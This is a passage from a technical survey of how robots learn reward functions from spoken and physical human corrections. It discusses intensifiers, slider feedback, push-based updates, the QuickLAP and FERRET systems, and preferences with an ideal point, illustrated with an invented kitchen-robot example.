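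A user who says "slower" is comparing the next trip with the last one, while a user who says "too fast" is comparing the last trip with the highest speed they find acceptable. Even a user who likes speed can say "too fast" when the robot has passed that limit. "Much too fast" means the robot was far above the limit, but it doesn't mean that slower is always better.

Nouwen argues that limits of this kind are common because people tend to find the extremes of a scale excessive. A nice day is warm but not too warm, and good food is neither bland nor too salty. A reward with an ideal point could represent such a limit, but a linear reward can't, because it favours either less speed at every level or more. A robot with a linear reward can only treat "much too fast" as an emphatic "slower", so it may keep slowing down after reaching a speed the user would accept. Yow and colleagues make the same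 simplification in their feeding robot, where "Too fast" shares an entry with "Move slower" and "Decrease speed".

The size of an excess also differs from its importance. If the user says the robot's arm is "a bit too close" to a gas flame, she is asking for a small change, but she may care about it more than about anything else on the trip.

### Measuring the strength of adverbs

Psychologists were trying to quantify such words well before anyone used them to correct robots. Hersh and Caramazza describe an early finding by Mosier, who asked people to rate evaluative adjectives with and without intensifiers such as "very" and "extremely". Adding an intensifier moved an adjective's meaning away from the neutral point. *Adverbs as Multipliers* (Cliff, 1959) started from this result.

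According to Nouwen's summary in a separate abstract, Cliff's idea is that each adverb multiplies the adjective's value by its own factor. The kitchen robot's invented numbers work the same way, since "slower" is a change of one step and the modifiers multiply that step by 0.3 or 2.5. Multiplication needs a zero point. For comparative corrections, the obvious one is "no change", but it is unclear what speed would be neutral for "very fast".

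A designer still can't just copy factors from a table of adverbs. English speakers say "very slow" but "much slower", and a factor for an adverb that modifies "good" may not apply to changes in speed. The factors may also differ between languages. Cliff (1960), in *Adverb-Adjective Combination in Overseas Groups*, extended the work to groups abroad, but concluded only that this type of analysis might be of some use for comparing languages. Nouwen's abstract also mentions that intensifiers seem to add nothing in some experiments.

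Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, measured the strength of 40 intensifiers in dollars. They asked 30 people, one of whom they later excluded, to estimate the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers from descriptions such as "very expensive". Longer and rarer intensifiers led to higher estimates. For a word of average frequency, an extra syllable raised the estimated price by about 9 per cent.

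Bennett and Goodman explain this by the effort it takes to say each intensifier, rather than by giving each one its own meaning. In their model, a listener assumes that a speaker wouldn't make the effort to say "phenomenally expensive" if "expensive" would do, and so infers an unusually high price. In a simulation with three intensifiers that differed only in how much effort they took to say, listeners inferred the most extreme price from the one that took the most effort.

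Nouwen objects that effort can't be the whole explanation, because an intensifier's original meaning seems to affect the degree it expresses. Adverbs from negative adjectives, such as "terribly" and "horribly", tend to express a high degree, while those from positive adjectives, such as "pretty" and "fairly", tend to express a moderate one. He tested this by asking 61 people to move a slider to the temperature they associated with sentences like "It's horribly warm today", said on a spring day in New York. He acknowledges that the pattern is only a tendency, and it is hard to say whether some adverbs, such as "disappointingly", express a high or a moderate degree.

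Either theory could help a robot guess the strength of an intensifier that its designer never listed, but neither gives the size of the speed change in centimetres per second. The right size also depends on what the robot is doing. Bennett and Goodman point out that the gap between "expensive" and "very expensive" is far larger for a space station than for a cup of coffee. Similarly, slowing down by 25 centimetres per second would stop a kitchen robot moving at that speed, but passengers in a car might not notice it. A designer could define a step relative to the range of speeds that the robot normally uses for the task.

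### Intensity in systems that edit trajectories

Yow and colleagues' ExTraCT, which reshapes a robot arm's path without learning a reward, ignores degree modifiers. It computes a push for each point on the path and multiplies every push by the same strength factor. The researchers set this factor to 1.0 for all corrections and left it to future work to adjust it for intensity, so "a lot further away from the bowl" and "a bit further away from the bowl" move the path by the same amount.

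The sentence embeddings that the system uses to match phrases would be a poor source for the missing number. In similarity to "Stay further away from the Egyptian cat", "Stay a lot further away from the Egyptian cat" scored 0.98, "Stay a lot closer" 0.88 and "Stay a bit closer" 0.87, so the modifier made almost no difference to the score. Modifiers can also lead the system to match a phrase to one with the opposite direction. It matched "Drive a lot closer to the meat market" to "Stay a lot further away from meat market", probably in part because both contain "a lot".

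In their evaluation, Yow and colleagues estimated how strongly a system responded to each correction along an axis, such as up or left. They generated versions of the path with strength factors from −2.5 to 2.5 and found the one closest to the system's output. But they counted the output as correct whenever the factor had the right sign. The same procedure could test whether a system moves farther after "a lot higher" than after "a bit higher".

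Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues (2022), in *LATTE*, built intensity into their training data instead. LaTTe is a neural network that takes a path, a sentence and images of nearby objects and produces a new path. To create each example, a program picked a sentence from a word bank, calculated a field of forces around the objects and bent the original path along the field. Words such as "very" and "a bit" could change the strength of the field. The researchers generated 100,000 examples and trained the network on 70,000 of them.

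The network can therefore learn that "a bit" means a smaller change, but the size of the difference comes from a function the researchers wrote, not from measurements of what people mean. LaTTe has a separate setting, the locality factor, for how much of the path a correction should affect. A robot needs this information too, because "much farther from the table" could mean moving farther away at one point or keeping the same distance for longer.

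The size of a change matters little if its direction is wrong. On 65,261 examples from LaTTe's own dataset, Yow and colleagues found that LaTTe moved the path the right way for only 53 per cent of corrections about distance from an object, compared with 86 per cent for ExTraCT. In their simulation study, participants preferred ExTraCT's result after 85.5 per cent of corrections, even though it has only one intensity. The study wasn't designed to test modifiers, so it can't show how much people would value a system that got both direction and size right.

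### Learning from a slider

A person can also say directly how strongly they prefer one option. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people two trajectories and let them move a slider between a strong preference for one and a strong preference for the other, with no preference in the middle.

They assumed that the slider's position ψ, a number from −1 to 1, is proportional to the difference in reward:

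ψ = (R(ξ_A) − R(ξ_B)) / (αδ).

Here ψ is a slider position, not a phrase vector. δ is the largest reward difference between any two trajectories the robot can produce. This person pushes the slider all the way when the reward difference is at least αδ, where α is between 0 and 1.

The kitchen robot's owner scores the slow, wide trip at 1.4 and the fast, close one at −1.4. If these are the best and worst trips available, δ is 2.8. When she compares the slow, wide trip with the average one, which has a reward of 0, the difference is 1.4. With the same preferences, she moves the slider halfway towards the slow, wide trip if α = 1 and all the way if α = 0.5.

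If people made no errors and the robot knew α, a slider position short of the end would give the robot an equation for the weights, whereas a simple choice gives only an inequality. A slider at the end would also give an inequality, but a tighter one, because the reward difference must be at least αδ instead of at least zero. This minimum is a margin like the one for "much slower", but it applies to the reward difference between two trajectories the person has seen.

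Treating strength as a measurement also avoids the problem with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the kitchen robot took each invented number as a measurement of s with normally distributed errors of standard deviation one. With the same prior, its estimate of s would be half the number, or 0.15 for "a bit slower", 1.25 for "much slower" and 5 for "enormously slower", so a stronger word would always lead to a larger weight.

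Wilde and colleagues tested the slider in a driving simulation with ten features and 71 sets of preferences, each with four values of α. The baseline was a choice between two trajectories, with "about equal" as a third option. When the robot picked its questions by information gain, the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights after 20 questions was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the baseline. When it picked them at random, the similarity was 0.75 with the slider and 0.64 with the baseline.

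The results with people were more mixed. In two online studies, 18 and 14 participants taught a robot how to serve a drink by answering ten questions with each method. The rewards learned from the slider better predicted participants' answers to ten further questions, but in the main analysis those questions also used the slider, which may have favoured the method trained on slider answers. Participants' ratings of the resulting trajectories did not differ significantly between the methods. Participants found choices slightly easier than the slider and rated the two about equally expressive.

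People also used the slider less precisely than the simulated users did. The simulated users' errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, but based on pilot tests, Wilde and colleagues used 0.35 for real people, more than a sixth of the slider's length. With errors that large, a few phrases from "a bit" to "much" might convey nearly as much information as a continuous scale, though the researchers didn't test this.

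Translating those phrases into slider positions would still be a mistake, because the slider measures how much better one trajectory is than another, while "much" in "much slower" describes how much the speed should change. A person can have a weak preference for a large change, as in "I'd slightly prefer it to go much slower". A robot given only "much slower" has to guess how strong the preference is.

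### Calibrating the robot to the speaker

People can mean different amounts by "a bit". In Bennett and Goodman's price experiment, the length and frequency of the intensifier explained only 1.5 per cent of the variation in estimates. Adding differences between participants and between objects raised this to 72 per cent. Some of that increase must come from laptops costing more than coffee makers, but the result still suggests that one table of strengths is unlikely to fit everyone. Nouwen adjusted for differences between people by normalising each person's answers. This works in a survey where everyone rates the same 50 phrases, but a robot can't do it after hearing three remarks from a new user.

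The robot doesn't always need to know how much a speaker exaggerates. Suppose a speaker uses words twice as strong as other people's for every feature. If modifiers set the learning rate and the robot starts from zero, one step for "much slower" and one for "a bit farther" give the weights (−1.25, 0.15). Doubling both rates gives (−2.5, 0.3), which has the same direction and ranks all trips the same way. The exaggeration matters if the speaker exaggerates only about speed, or if the modifier sets the next motion, because the robot then has to slow down by a definite amount.

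When the amount matters, the robot can use the owner's next correction to refine its estimate of "a bit". Suppose she says "a bit slower" and the robot slows down by 3 centimetres per second. If she says "a bit slower" again, the change was probably too small, and if she says "a bit faster", it was probably too large. If the robot slows down by another 3 centimetres per second and she then says nothing, her first "a bit" may have meant about 6. The robot could raise her personal value from 0.3 steps to 0.45, halfway to the suggested 0.6, and adjust it further as it gets more evidence.

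Each of these inferences can fail. The owner may have gone quiet because she gave up, or her second remark may have been a new request that she made after seeing the slower trip. People also adapt to machines, so if she learns that "a bit" has little effect, she may start saying "much slower" for the same small change, at the same time as the robot starts to respond more strongly to everything she says.

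Wilde and colleagues accounted for differences between people by estimating α together with the weights, so each answer updates the robot's estimates of both what the person wants and how they use the slider. A robot that learns from speech could likewise estimate a personal strength factor for modifiers, but it would need remarks that help distinguish how someone speaks from what they want. If a user only ever says "much slower", the robot can't tell whether they speak emphatically or want a large change. The user's reaction to a trip that is slower by a known amount would help distinguish these possibilities.

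## How spoken corrections compare with physical ones

A remark such as "slower" names a feature, but the robot has to guess how large a change the speaker wants. The robot can measure the size of a push, but a push usually changes several features at once, including some that the person didn't mean to change.

Robots traditionally treated a person's push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, a common method, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that such a push is often a sign that the robot's reward is wrong. In their example, an arm carries a mug too high above a table and a person pushes it down. The robot should then keep the mug low for the rest of the task.

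*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gave a reason for changing a robot's reward and not just its path. A robot that learns a new reward when someone pushes it closer to one table will also move closer to a second table.

### From a push to new weights

A push lasts only a moment, but the reward applies to whole trajectories. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore spread the effect of the push along the robot's planned trajectory, ξ_R, so that it bends smoothly, and bends more when the push is harder. They treat the resulting trajectory, ξ_H, as the one the person intended. The feature difference is ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R).

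They assume that people choose ξ_H for its high reward but dislike the effort of pushing, which grows with the distance between the two trajectories:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, w) ∝ exp(w·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²).

Here λ says how much effort counts against reward. To turn this expression into a probability, the robot would have to add it up over every trajectory the person could have chosen. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate that total from the trajectories near ξ_R, which gives

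P(ξ_H | ξ_R, w) ≈ exp(w·ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²).

The robot also has a prior belief that the true weights are close to its estimate ŵ, in the form of a normal distribution with variance α. The effort term doesn't contain w, so it drops out, and the most probable weights are those that maximise

w·ΔΦ − ‖w − ŵ‖²/(2α).

Setting the gradient to zero gives ΔΦ − (w − ŵ)/α = 0, so the new estimate is

ŵ + αΔΦ.

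(Bajcsy and colleagues centre the prior on the robot's first estimate and add up the evidence from every push so far, which leads to the same update.)

The update changes each weight by α times the change in its feature. Like the shift reading, it moves the weights relative to the current estimate, but it also uses the size of the correction, which the directional key presses discussed earlier do not. An expected "slower" counts for less under the Bradley–Terry model, but this update has no equivalent discount. Ten identical pushes move the weights ten times as far as one, and the weights stop moving only when the person no longer sees a reason to push.

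Because λ drops out, the robot can't account for differences in people's strength. If a frail person struggles to move the arm by 2 centimetres, the robot learns as little as it would from a stronger person's light tap, even though the frail person may have a much stronger preference.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the update on a robot arm with seven joints. Participants physically corrected the arm so that it would keep a cup upright, carry a cup at the right distance from a table, or avoid a laptop. On all three tasks, they pushed with less effort and for less time when the robot learned than when it used impedance control alone. The researchers chose the desired behaviour and showed it to participants beforehand, so the experiment tested whether people could teach a given reward, not whether the robot could learn participants' own preferences. In later simulations by Losey and colleagues,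 the update performed almost as well as a much slower calculation that solved the full problem offline.

### What a push changes by accident

In the invented kitchen example, suppose the robot estimates the owner's weights as (0.6, 0.8) and makes the trip with those features. Her actual weights are (−0.6, 0.8), so the trip is the right distance from the table but far too fast, and she scores it at 0.28. Her favourite trip, (−0.6, 0.8), is 1.2 steps slower.

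She takes hold of the robot's arm and slows it by 12 centimetres per second, which is exactly the change she wants. But she also pulls it 11 centimetres towards the table without meaning to. The feature difference is (−1.2, −1.1). If α is 1, the new weights are

(0.6 − 1.2, 0.8 − 1.1) = (−0.6, −0.3).

The weight on speed is now exactly right, but the robot infers that she likes being close to the table. She scores its next trip, (−0.89, −0.45), at 0.18, which is even lower than her score for the trip she corrected.

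If she had said "slower", the robot would have added (−1, 0) and reached the weights (−0.4, 0.8), and she would have scored the next trip at 0.98. The step of 1 is a guess, but in this case a poor guess would still have helped. Steps of 0.3 and 2.5 would have produced trips she scored at 0.54 and 0.86, both well above 0.28.

The guess matters more when the robot is almost right. If its estimate is (−0.5, 0.87), the owner scores its trip at 0.99 and wants it only slightly slower. A full step for "slower" overshoots, and the score drops to 0.92. A gentle push that slowed the robot by 1 centimetre per second and changed nothing else would have raised the score to nearly 1. Words therefore seem most useful for large errors, and pushes for fine adjustments if the person can push without disturbing other features.

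Because a robot arm's joints are linked, a person who pushes on its hand can't easily control the hand's height, angle and speed separately. A push meant to correct one of these can also change what the robot learns about the others, which Losey and colleagues call unintended learning.

### One feature at a time

As a simple remedy, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed in 2018 updating only one weight after each push. Their abstract, quoted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's news item *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), says that real users don't give optimal corrections that isolate what they want to change. The method assumes that a person is trying to correct one thing at a time and picks the feature most closely related to the push. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) describe this as updating the feature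 that changed most and report that it reduced unintended learning.

In the kitchen, speed changed by 1.2 steps and distance by 1.1. A robot that follows this rule updates only the speed weight and arrives at (−0.6, 0.8), the owner's exact weights.

But if she had pulled the arm 13 centimetres towards the table instead of 11, distance would have changed most, and the robot would have updated only that weight, giving weights of (0.6, −0.5). Its next trip would be fast and close to the table, and she would score it at −0.97, where −1 is the worst possible score. Updating both weights would have led to a trip with a score of −0.05. Updating only one weight removes the side effects of a correction if the robot picks the feature the person meant to change, but otherwise the robot learns only from a side effect.

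Like the implicit loss, the rule depends on the designer's units. With speed steps of 20 centimetres per second, the original push would have changed speed by 0.6 steps, and the robot would have picked distance. Normalising every feature to between 0 and 1, as Losey and colleagues do, makes the comparison less arbitrary, but the result still depends on the range the designer chose for each feature.

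If the owner says "slower" while she pulls, the robot no longer has to infer the feature from the size of the changes.

### Combining a push and a remark

In QuickLAP, Abi Nader and colleagues send the language model two requests after each correction. In response to the first, the model returns a feature mask, r, with a 1 for each feature relevant to the remark and a 0 for the others. The prompt, printed in their appendix, includes a warning that a feature may be irrelevant even if the push changed it a lot.

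For each feature, the second request returns μ, a proposed change in the weight, and m, a confidence between 0 and 1 that describes how precisely the remark specifies that change. In the earlier puddle and cone example, "Stay away!" may produce a mask that includes both objects, with moderate confidence and a small μ, while "Stay away from cones" produces a mask that includes only the cone, with high confidence and a larger μ.

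The system combines these numbers with the push separately for each feature. In the formulas below, w, ŵ, ΔΦ, r, μ and m all refer to a single feature.

The mask sets the prior. The robot assumes that w is normally distributed around ŵ with precision Λ, which is one divided by the variance:

Λ = 1/(α(r + ε)).

The constant ε is small, so a relevant feature has a variance of about α and its weight can move freely. An irrelevant feature has a variance close to zero, which holds its weight near the current estimate.

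The proposed change is treated as a noisy measurement of w* − ŵ, with normally distributed errors of variance σ². This is the shift reading with an amount attached, because μ estimates how far the true weight is from the robot's estimate as well as in which direction. The variance depends on the confidence:

σ² = k²(1 − m)²/(ε′ + m)²,

where k sets the scale and ε′ is another small constant. A confidence near 1 makes the variance almost zero, and a confidence near 0 makes it very large.

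The push contributes wΔΦ, as before. Adding the three parts gives the logarithm of the posterior probability, up to a constant:

wΔΦ − Λ(w − ŵ)²/2 − (μ − (w − ŵ))²/(2σ²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔΦ − Λ(w − ŵ) + (μ − (w − ŵ))/σ² = 0, and solving for w gives the new estimate:

ŵ + (σ²ΔΦ + μ)/(Λσ² + 1).

The robot can calculate this immediately, without training or searching. With a prior precision of 1, the update is a weighted average of the push and the proposed change. The confidence values in this table assume that k is 1 and ignore ε′.

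| Language variance σ² | Confidence m | Factor on μ | Factor on ΔΦ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

If the person says nothing, the variance is infinite and the formula becomes ŵ + ΔΦ/Λ, which is the update from a push alone.

Suppose the kitchen robot uses this formula when the owner pulls its arm and says "slower". The mask is 1 for speed and 0 for distance, and the language model outputs a change of −1 for the speed weight and 0 for the distance weight. If the precision is 1 for speed and 100 for distance, the accidental movement towards the table changes the distance weight by only −0.01. The speed weight goes from 0.6 to −0.42 if the language variance is 0.1, and to −0.58 if it is 10.

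The true weight is −0.6, so the robot does better here when it has less confidence in the proposed change. "Slower" makes clear which feature is wrong but not by how much, and the push measured the amount correctly. A mask of 1 with a low confidence would represent this well. But in Abi Nader and colleagues' example, the confidence rises because the speaker names the cone, even though this doesn't clarify the size of the change. The robot then takes the size mostly from the language model's estimate and largely ignores the push, the only part of the correction with a measured size.

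### The cap on the proposed change

According to the appendix, Abi Nader and colleagues also capped μ at five times the size of ΔΦ for the same feature to keep learning stable.

A remark can count for more than the factors suggest. A push might change a feature by 0.2, while the language model can propose a change of up to 1 for a remark. At a variance of 1, the factors are equal, but the remark contributes 0.5 to the new weight and the push only 0.1. Even at a variance of 10, the remark can contribute half as much as the push.

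The other is that a remark can't change the weight of a feature the push didn't affect. If the owner nudges the robot sideways without changing its speed and says "slower", ΔΦ is 0 for speed, so the cap reduces μ to 0 and the weight doesn't change. For the same reason, someone who only speaks teaches the robot nothing. Abi Nader and colleagues designed the system for remarks that accompany a push and left purely spoken corrections to future work, so their results don't directly show how well a robot could learn from speech alone.

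### Results in simulation

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP on a simulated arm that had to carry a block to a target without hitting another block. Every push away from the obstacle also moved the arm away from the target. The simulated user made one of six remarks, ranging from "Avoid the obstacle" to "AHH!".

Error was the squared distance between the learned and true weights, each scaled to length one, divided by the number of features. The average error was 0.102 with pushes only, 0.043 with language only and 0.044 with both. The appendix gives true weights of 25 for bringing the block close to the target, 10 for distance from the obstacle and 2 or less for the other five features. Giving all seven features the same weight would produce an error of 0.122, so the robot learned little from pushes alone.

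A fourth version used the mask to decide which weights the push could change, but ignored the proposed changes. Its error was 0.100, almost the same as with pushes only, so knowing which features the remark was about didn't help much in this task. Nearly all of the improvement came from the language model's proposals for how far each weight should move.

The mask helped more in the driving simulator. The simulated driver's reward gave the most weight to keeping away from traffic cones and other cars, and the driver corrected the car four times as it approached a cone. A program generated each correction by planning with the true weights, so the corrections had no steering errors. They still changed several features at once, which shows that side effects are a problem even when the steering is perfect.

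| Driving scene | Pushes only | Pushes with mask | QuickLAP | Reduction from pushes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Cones, puddles and cars, four lanes | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

According to the abstract, QuickLAP reduced error by over 70 per cent compared with pushes only and with a simpler way of combining the two signals. Compared with pushes only, the reduction exceeded 70 per cent in the two simplest driving scenes, but not in the other two or with the arm, where it was 56 per cent. The average error across the four driving scenes fell by 59 per cent, from 0.514 to 0.209. Compared with the masked version, the reduction exceeded 70 per cent in only one scene.

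That scene, with the cone and the puddle, also has the least reliable figure. The reported standard error across the six remarks is 0.109, larger than the mean of 0.076. This is impossible for six errors that can't be negative, so the number may be a standard deviation or a misprint.

QuickLAP had a much lower error than learning from pushes alone, even when the spoken correction was vague. Its average error was 0.167 for "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.277 for "Be careful". After one correction, its error was already lower than that of either push-based version after four.

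The language-only version did about as well as the full system, QuickLAP, in driving too. Its error in the four-lane scene was 0.202, compared with 0.206 for QuickLAP. But the name "language only" is misleading, because although the calculation leaves out the push, the language model's prompt still includes the feature changes that the push caused.

The test without this context, described earlier, is closer to a comparison with speech alone, and error rose in both the driving and arm simulations. Even then, the user was physically correcting the robot while speaking, and only the language model lacked that context.

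### Results with people

In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves in three dimensions, while explaining their corrections aloud. As in the fully simulated tests, QuickLAP and the language-only version performed about equally well, and both did better than pushes alone.

The results were different when 15 less experienced people taught a simulated car with a steering wheel. The error was 0.58 with physical corrections only, 0.57 with language only and 0.46 with QuickLAP, which uses both. QuickLAP's improvement over each of the others was statistically significant, but it was only about 20 per cent.

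Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the weaker performance of language alone to the way ordinary people talk. Each simulated user's remark corresponded closely to one of the robot's features, such as distance from a cone, but participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which describes a manoeuvre. The robot had features for staying centred in its lane and keeping distance from obstacles, but none for being in the right-hand lane, so the language model had to guess why the driver wanted to go there. The steering movement at least showed what moving right would change.

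Some of the gap between simulated and real users may come from the study's procedure rather than from how people speak. Two versions of the paper describe that procedure differently. The later one says that participants gave both physical and spoken input. An earlier one says that the input depended on the method, so participants in the language-only condition spoke without making a physical correction, although they still had to move the wheel to start the recording. If so, the language model had little physical context in this condition, and the cap may have kept its proposals small.

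The error values are also hard to interpret on their own. Under the stated formula, two weight vectors at right angles have an error of 2 divided by the number of features, or 0.33 for six features. An error of 0.46 would mean that QuickLAP's learned weights were usually more than 90 degrees from the true ones, which seems unlikely for a system whose results people preferred. The researchers may therefore have calculated the driving errors without dividing by the number of features. The figures are still useful for comparing methods.

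Participants ranked QuickLAP above both alternatives and found it significantly more understandable and collaborative than physical corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use. QuickLAP averaged 2.53 on a seven-point scale for ease of use, and the other two methods scored lower. Having to steer and speak at the same time may be part of the reason.

A few examples show how spoken and physical corrections can compensate for each other's errors. One participant pronounced "cone" as "coin", and the language model interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone but no coin. Another said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards an obstacle. Suppose the steering changed the distance feature by −0.2 and the language model proposed a change of 1 (both numbers are invented). With a language variance of 0.1, the weight on distance rises by 0.89, as the driver intended.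 With a variance of 10, it falls by 0.09, so the remark can correct the steering error only if the language model is confident enough. Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically measure how well the system handles such contradictions.

Speech is also slower than a push. Recording a remark took about one second, transcribing it took one or two, and each of the two requests to the language model took between 0.4 and 1.5 seconds, so the weights changed about three to six seconds after the person started speaking. That is too slow for a driver about to hit a cone, who needs the steering wheel to respond immediately and can explain the reason afterwards.

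The participants were 22 to 35 years old, came from the local campus and often had a technical background. As in the experiment by Bajcsy and colleagues, they taught a behaviour that the researchers had shown them rather than their own preferences.

### Moving the objects instead of the robot

A person can also correct the scene instead of the motion. Ngui and colleagues propose replaying the same robot motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. Pulling a robot's arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, path length and distance from the edge of the table. Sliding the laptop out from under the arm leaves the motion unchanged, so only the laptop's position can explain the correction.

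A correction made by moving an object would fit the update used for a push. Suppose the owner leaves the kitchen robot's trip unchanged and slides the table 10 centimetres away from its path. The feature difference is (0, 1). Like "farther from the table", it affects only the weight on distance, but it also has a measured size. (Sliding the table towards a chair could change other features, if the reward included the distance between them.) She couldn't ask for a slower trip this way, because moving objects doesn't change the robot's speed.

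Ngui and colleagues used these edits to learn new features instead of weights. Their system, FERRET, learns from traces, which are sequences of situations that begin where a feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach it to avoid a laptop, a person can start with the laptop under the robot's arm and gradually move the two apart. A neural network trained with a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model learns to give each situation a value that falls along the trace. People record the traces in extended reality, where they can put a virtual robot in a bad position without damaging anything.

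In one test, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. When the traces showed the robot moving away from both, none of the models could learn which object to avoid. When the traces instead showed the laptop moving while the robot's motion stayed the same, a version of FERRET that received each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned a feature close to the correct one. Two other versions, which had to infer such relations from a graph of the scene, learned to avoid too wide an area.

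Some preferences concern only the objects, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop. Pushing the robot doesn't change the distance between the cup and the laptop, so a person can't express this preference with a push, but they can by moving the cup. They can also express it in words if the robot already has a feature for that distance or can create one.

The researchers made all the traces themselves and haven't yet tested the method with users, so it isn't known whether people would find moving objects more natural than pushing the robot or talking to it. They plan to study this and to learn weights from edits that stop as soon as the robot's motion becomes acceptable.

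## When the user wants neither the most nor the least of a feature

Suppose a new user of the invented kitchen robot likes it to move at 0.3 metres per second. She says "slower" when it passes her at 0.5 and "faster" when it passes her at 0.2. Both remarks are accurate, but under the sign reading, the first means that her weight on speed is negative and the second means that it is positive, so no usable weight satisfies both.

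For this user, more speed is better up to some level and worse beyond it, so speed is a non-monotone feature. The level she likes best is her ideal point. A reward that is linear in speed alone can't represent this preference, because any nonzero weight makes one of the robot's two speed limits the best speed, and a zero weight makes all speeds equally good.

Treating the remarks as noisy removes the contradiction, but the robot can still fail to settle on a middle speed. Suppose it can move at any speed from 0.1 to 1 metre per second, starts with a speed weight of zero, and takes one gradient step on the explicit loss after each remark, at a learning rate of 1. After the user's first "slower", the weight is −0.5 and the robot makes its next trip at 0.1 metres per second. She says "faster", the weight rises to 0.12, and the robot makes the following trip at 1 metre per second. The weight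 then changes sign after every remark, so the robot alternates between its lowest and highest speeds for as long as she keeps correcting it.

### Reading a phrase as a slope

A designer can repair this by adding the square of the speed as a second feature. The reward for moving at speed s is then

R(s) = a·s + b·s²,

which is still linear in the weights, a and b. With a = 0.6 and b = −1, the reward peaks at 0.3, so there are now weights that describe this user.

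The phrases also need a new reading. "Faster" no longer means that speed is good in general, only that the reward would rise if the robot sped up a little. In other words, it gives the sign of the slope, a + 2bs, at the current speed. "Slower" at 0.5 and "faster" at 0.2 therefore mean

a + b < 0 and a + 0.4b > 0.

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives 0.6b < 0, so b is negative and the reward peaks at the ideal point, −a/(2b). The slope is positive at 0.2 and negative at 0.5, so the ideal point lies between those two speeds.

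Each remark still rules out a half-space of weights, now over the larger feature set. The direction vector d is (1, 2s) for "faster" and (−1, −2s) for "slower", and the condition is still w*·d > 0, as in the sign reading. But d now depends on the speed of the trip, so the robot has to store that speed along with the remark. On a clock face with a running to the right and b upwards, the two remarks leave the 23 degrees of weight directions that the hour hand covers between half past four and about a quarter past five.

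Further corrections narrow the interval because each new speed divides it at a different point. If the robot tries 0.35, the middle of the interval, she says "slower", so the ideal point must lie between 0.2 and 0.35. If the robot keeps trying the middle, five corrections narrow the interval from 30 centimetres per second to less than one, though she would probably stop correcting it before then.

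A single remark isn't enough to identify a peak, since a user who wants the lowest possible speed would also say "slower" at 0.5. Two remarks can also reveal a valley. Suppose a user says "farther away" when the robot waits 2 metres from her and "closer" when it waits at 1 metre. The slope for distance is positive at 2 and negative at 1, so b is positive and the worst distance lies between the two. She may want the robot either within reach or out of the way.

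Like other remarks about a single feature, these don't show how much the feature matters. Multiplying a and b by ten would make the peak ten times as steep, but she would still say the same things about speed.

### Steps that overshoot

The slope reading requires only the assumption that a small change would help. Slowing the robot down by a fixed step requires a stronger assumption, because the step can take it past the ideal speed.

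Let δ be the distance from the current speed to the ideal point, and let the robot take a step of length k towards it. Its new distance from the ideal point is |δ − k|. If the peak is symmetric, so that being too slow is as bad as being too fast by the same amount, the trip improves only if |δ − k| < δ. This holds when

0 < k < 2δ.

A correction moves the robot closer to the user's ideal point only if the step is shorter than twice the distance to that point. With steps of 0.1 metres per second, saying "slower" twice takes the robot from 0.5 to the user's ideal speed of 0.3. But if the robot starts at 0.34, "slower" takes it to 0.24, which is farther from 0.3.

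The limit changes if the peak isn't symmetric. Suppose each centimetre per second above the ideal speed is as bad as two below it. A robot that is too fast can then take a step of up to 3δ and still improve, while one that is too slow can take a step of only 1.5δ.

Overshoot also affects learning. In the system by Yang and colleagues, the robot assumes that the user prefers the imagined trajectory φ + ψ to φ, the one she watched. The length penalties in training make this step about as long as the radius of the space. If the user's reward falls with distance from an ideal point x in that space, the imagined trajectory is better only if

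ψ·(x − φ) > ‖ψ‖²/2.

For a phrase vector of length one, the ideal point must be more than half a radius away in the direction of the phrase.

Suppose speed is measured on a single axis from −1 to 1, and the user's ideal speed is 0. When the robot moves at 0.3, she says "slower", and it concludes that she prefers −0.7 to 0.3. When it moves at −0.3, she says "faster", and it concludes that she prefers 0.7 to −0.3. Both conclusions are false. With a reward of ax + bx², they imply that −a + 0.4b > 0 and a + 0.4b > 0, and adding these gives 0.8b > 0. Because b is positive, the robot infers a reward that is lowest near 0, the speed she likes best.

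If the robot had moved at 0.8 and −0.8 instead, the same two remarks would have given the right sign for b. The corrections therefore become misleading as the robot gets close to what the user wants.

Yang and colleagues' simulations couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated users' rewards were linear in the hand-made features. Their ten human participants could choose the speed they liked, and some may have wanted a medium one. But they rated whole trajectories, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the robot got the speed right.

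A designer could shorten the imagined step by comparing φ with φ + εψ for a small ε and dividing the difference in reward by ε. This changes nothing when the reward is linear, but when it is a neural network, which can represent a peak, it brings the explicit loss close to the slope reading. If ε is 0.1, the comparison is wrong only when the ideal point is less than 0.05 away in the direction of the phrase.

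### A preferred level or a trade-off?

A medium speed can also be best under a linear reward, if another feature pulls the other way. Suppose a second user dislikes speed but also dislikes waiting. Her weights are −1 per metre per second of speed and −0.025 per second of travel time. On a path of 3.6 metres, a trip at speed s takes 3.6/s seconds, so her reward is

−s − 0.09/s.

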